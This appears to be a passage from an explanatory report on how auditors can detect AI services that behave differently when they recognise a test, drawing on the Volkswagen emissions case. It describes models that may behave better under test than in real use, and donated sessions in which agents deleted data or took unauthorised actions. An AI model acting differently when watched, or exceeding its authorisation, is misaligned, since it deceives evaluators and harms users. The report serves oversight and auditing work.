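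An outsider can run a weaker version. She writes two versions of each task that differ only in how much they look like a test, for example by using an obvious placeholder in one and a realistic company name in the other, and sends them in random order. She also needs neutral rewordings as a baseline, as in the earlier name-swap example. To check that the change affects recognition, she asks the model in separate sessions whether each version looks like a test. If both versions look equally artificial, equal behaviour is no evidence that the model behaves the same when it recognises a test.

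This experiment needs many more calls when the realistic version only partly hides the test. If it lowers recognition from 80% to 60%, the model in the example reveals private data in 2% of those requests instead of 1%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting that difference takes about 2,300 calls per version. If the model always recognised one version and never recognised the other, the rates would be 0% and 5%, and about 150 calls per version would be enough.

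### Starting from real use

Using a real request as a test is easier than making an invented one look real. Li and colleagues describe a method that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025. The tester removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one, so everything the model reads is genuine.

However, the earlier replies may still come from a different model, which affects the result. When Li and colleagues showed coding sessions from ordinary use to models, the models answered "test" 41% of the time if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, 53% for a GPT model and 60% for a Gemini model. Regenerating up to nine messages did not remove the effect, so Li and colleagues recommend using conversations with models from the same family.

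The main drawback is limited access, since only the operator has a full record of ordinary traffic. An outsider can use published conversations, much as the API audits in the previous section used natural-looking prompts, but those conversations may differ from what the operator's customers send.

Users can also donate their records. Li and colleagues took many of their real coding sessions from DataClaw, a tool people use to publish their histories. One subset showed agents deleting data or taking actions that nobody had authorised. These records come from actual use, so there was no test to recognise. But nobody assigned the conditions at random, and an auditor cannot rerun a past session with one detail changed.

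Donors also choose which sessions to send. If 1% of sessions go wrong and people are five times as likely to donate those, about 4.8% of the donated sessions will be failures. Recruiting donors in advance and collecting all their later sessions avoids this bias. It does not solve the privacy problem, because a session can contain passwords or messages from people who never agreed to share them.

Recruiting donors in advance turns data donation into field measurement, the method that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award for the road study at about $69,387. The study could be this cheap because the effect was so large that two runs per route were enough. By the rule of three, testing for rare behaviours would take many more recordings.

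Field measurement can also include an experiment. With the volunteers' consent, the auditor adds an obvious sign of testing to a random half of their genuine requests. Because the requests are genuine, the auditor doesn't have to invent a convincing user. If the system behaves better when the sign is present, it is reacting to the sign.

### What inside access can settle

Field measurements show that behaviour differs, but that difference can have many causes. The engine code showed which conditions Volkswagen's software checked and what it changed. Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for the same kind of rule in more than 900 versions of the code, so no one had to guess which driving pattern would reveal it. The program took less than two minutes per version on average. It found a potential test detector in 406 versions, of which 333 had at least one active test profile.

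The search covered only rules that used distance curves, and Contag and colleagues found a timer-based rule in the Fiat 500X by hand. Investigators cannot tell from code who knew about a rule, so the Department of Justice relied on Volkswagen's internal records. These showed that engineers had objected in 2006 and that a supervisor had told them to continue. The timing of an inspection matters because some employees destroyed documents before they could be ordered to keep them.

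An AI service's logs can show which model, filter or price group was applied to each request, and its code can show why. Access to both would settle many of the questions in earlier sections, such as whether Instacart's price groups depended on personal data. It would also let an auditor directly compare the system's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.

Weights are harder to interpret, because a learned rule isn't written down anywhere. A probe can show that a model represents the difference between tests and real use, but not that the model acts on it. Researchers who have the weights can alter that representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This gives stronger evidence than any outside test, but researchers can still miss a rule they did not look for, as happened in the searches for planted triggers.

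Auditors must also confirm that the code or weights they inspect are the ones in use. Comparing the endpoint with a trusted copy, as described in the previous section, can help.

### Companies' objections

Privacy is the strongest objection to sharing logs, because they contain what users wrote. The auditor can avoid reading them by writing a query, having the company run it, and receiving only the totals. The company could falsify the totals, so before sending the query she can hold some conversations of her own through ordinary accounts, then check that the totals include them.

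Companies also worry about security. A stolen copy of the weights cannot be recovered, and a published description of a safety filter could help people get around it. Auditors can reduce the risk of theft by running their experiments on the company's machines, and the risk to the filter by reporting its details only to a regulator. Some risk remains, since every additional person with access could leak something.

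The third objection is that code contains trade secrets. Carmakers have trade secrets too, but US law requires them to disclose the part that matters most to a regulator. When applying for approval, they must give EPA a list of all devices that alter the emission controls, state the conditions each one senses, and justify each one (ICCT, 2016). EPA can then judge a claimed exemption before the car goes on sale.

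Volkswagen left its test detector off the list, so a duty to disclose works only if someone checks. But a list gives inspectors something to compare with the code and with road measurements. An AI company could similarly list every condition under which its service changes the model, the filter or the price, without handing over the rest of its code. Such a list would have included OpenAI's safety router, but it would omit any rule that a model had learned without its developer's knowledge.
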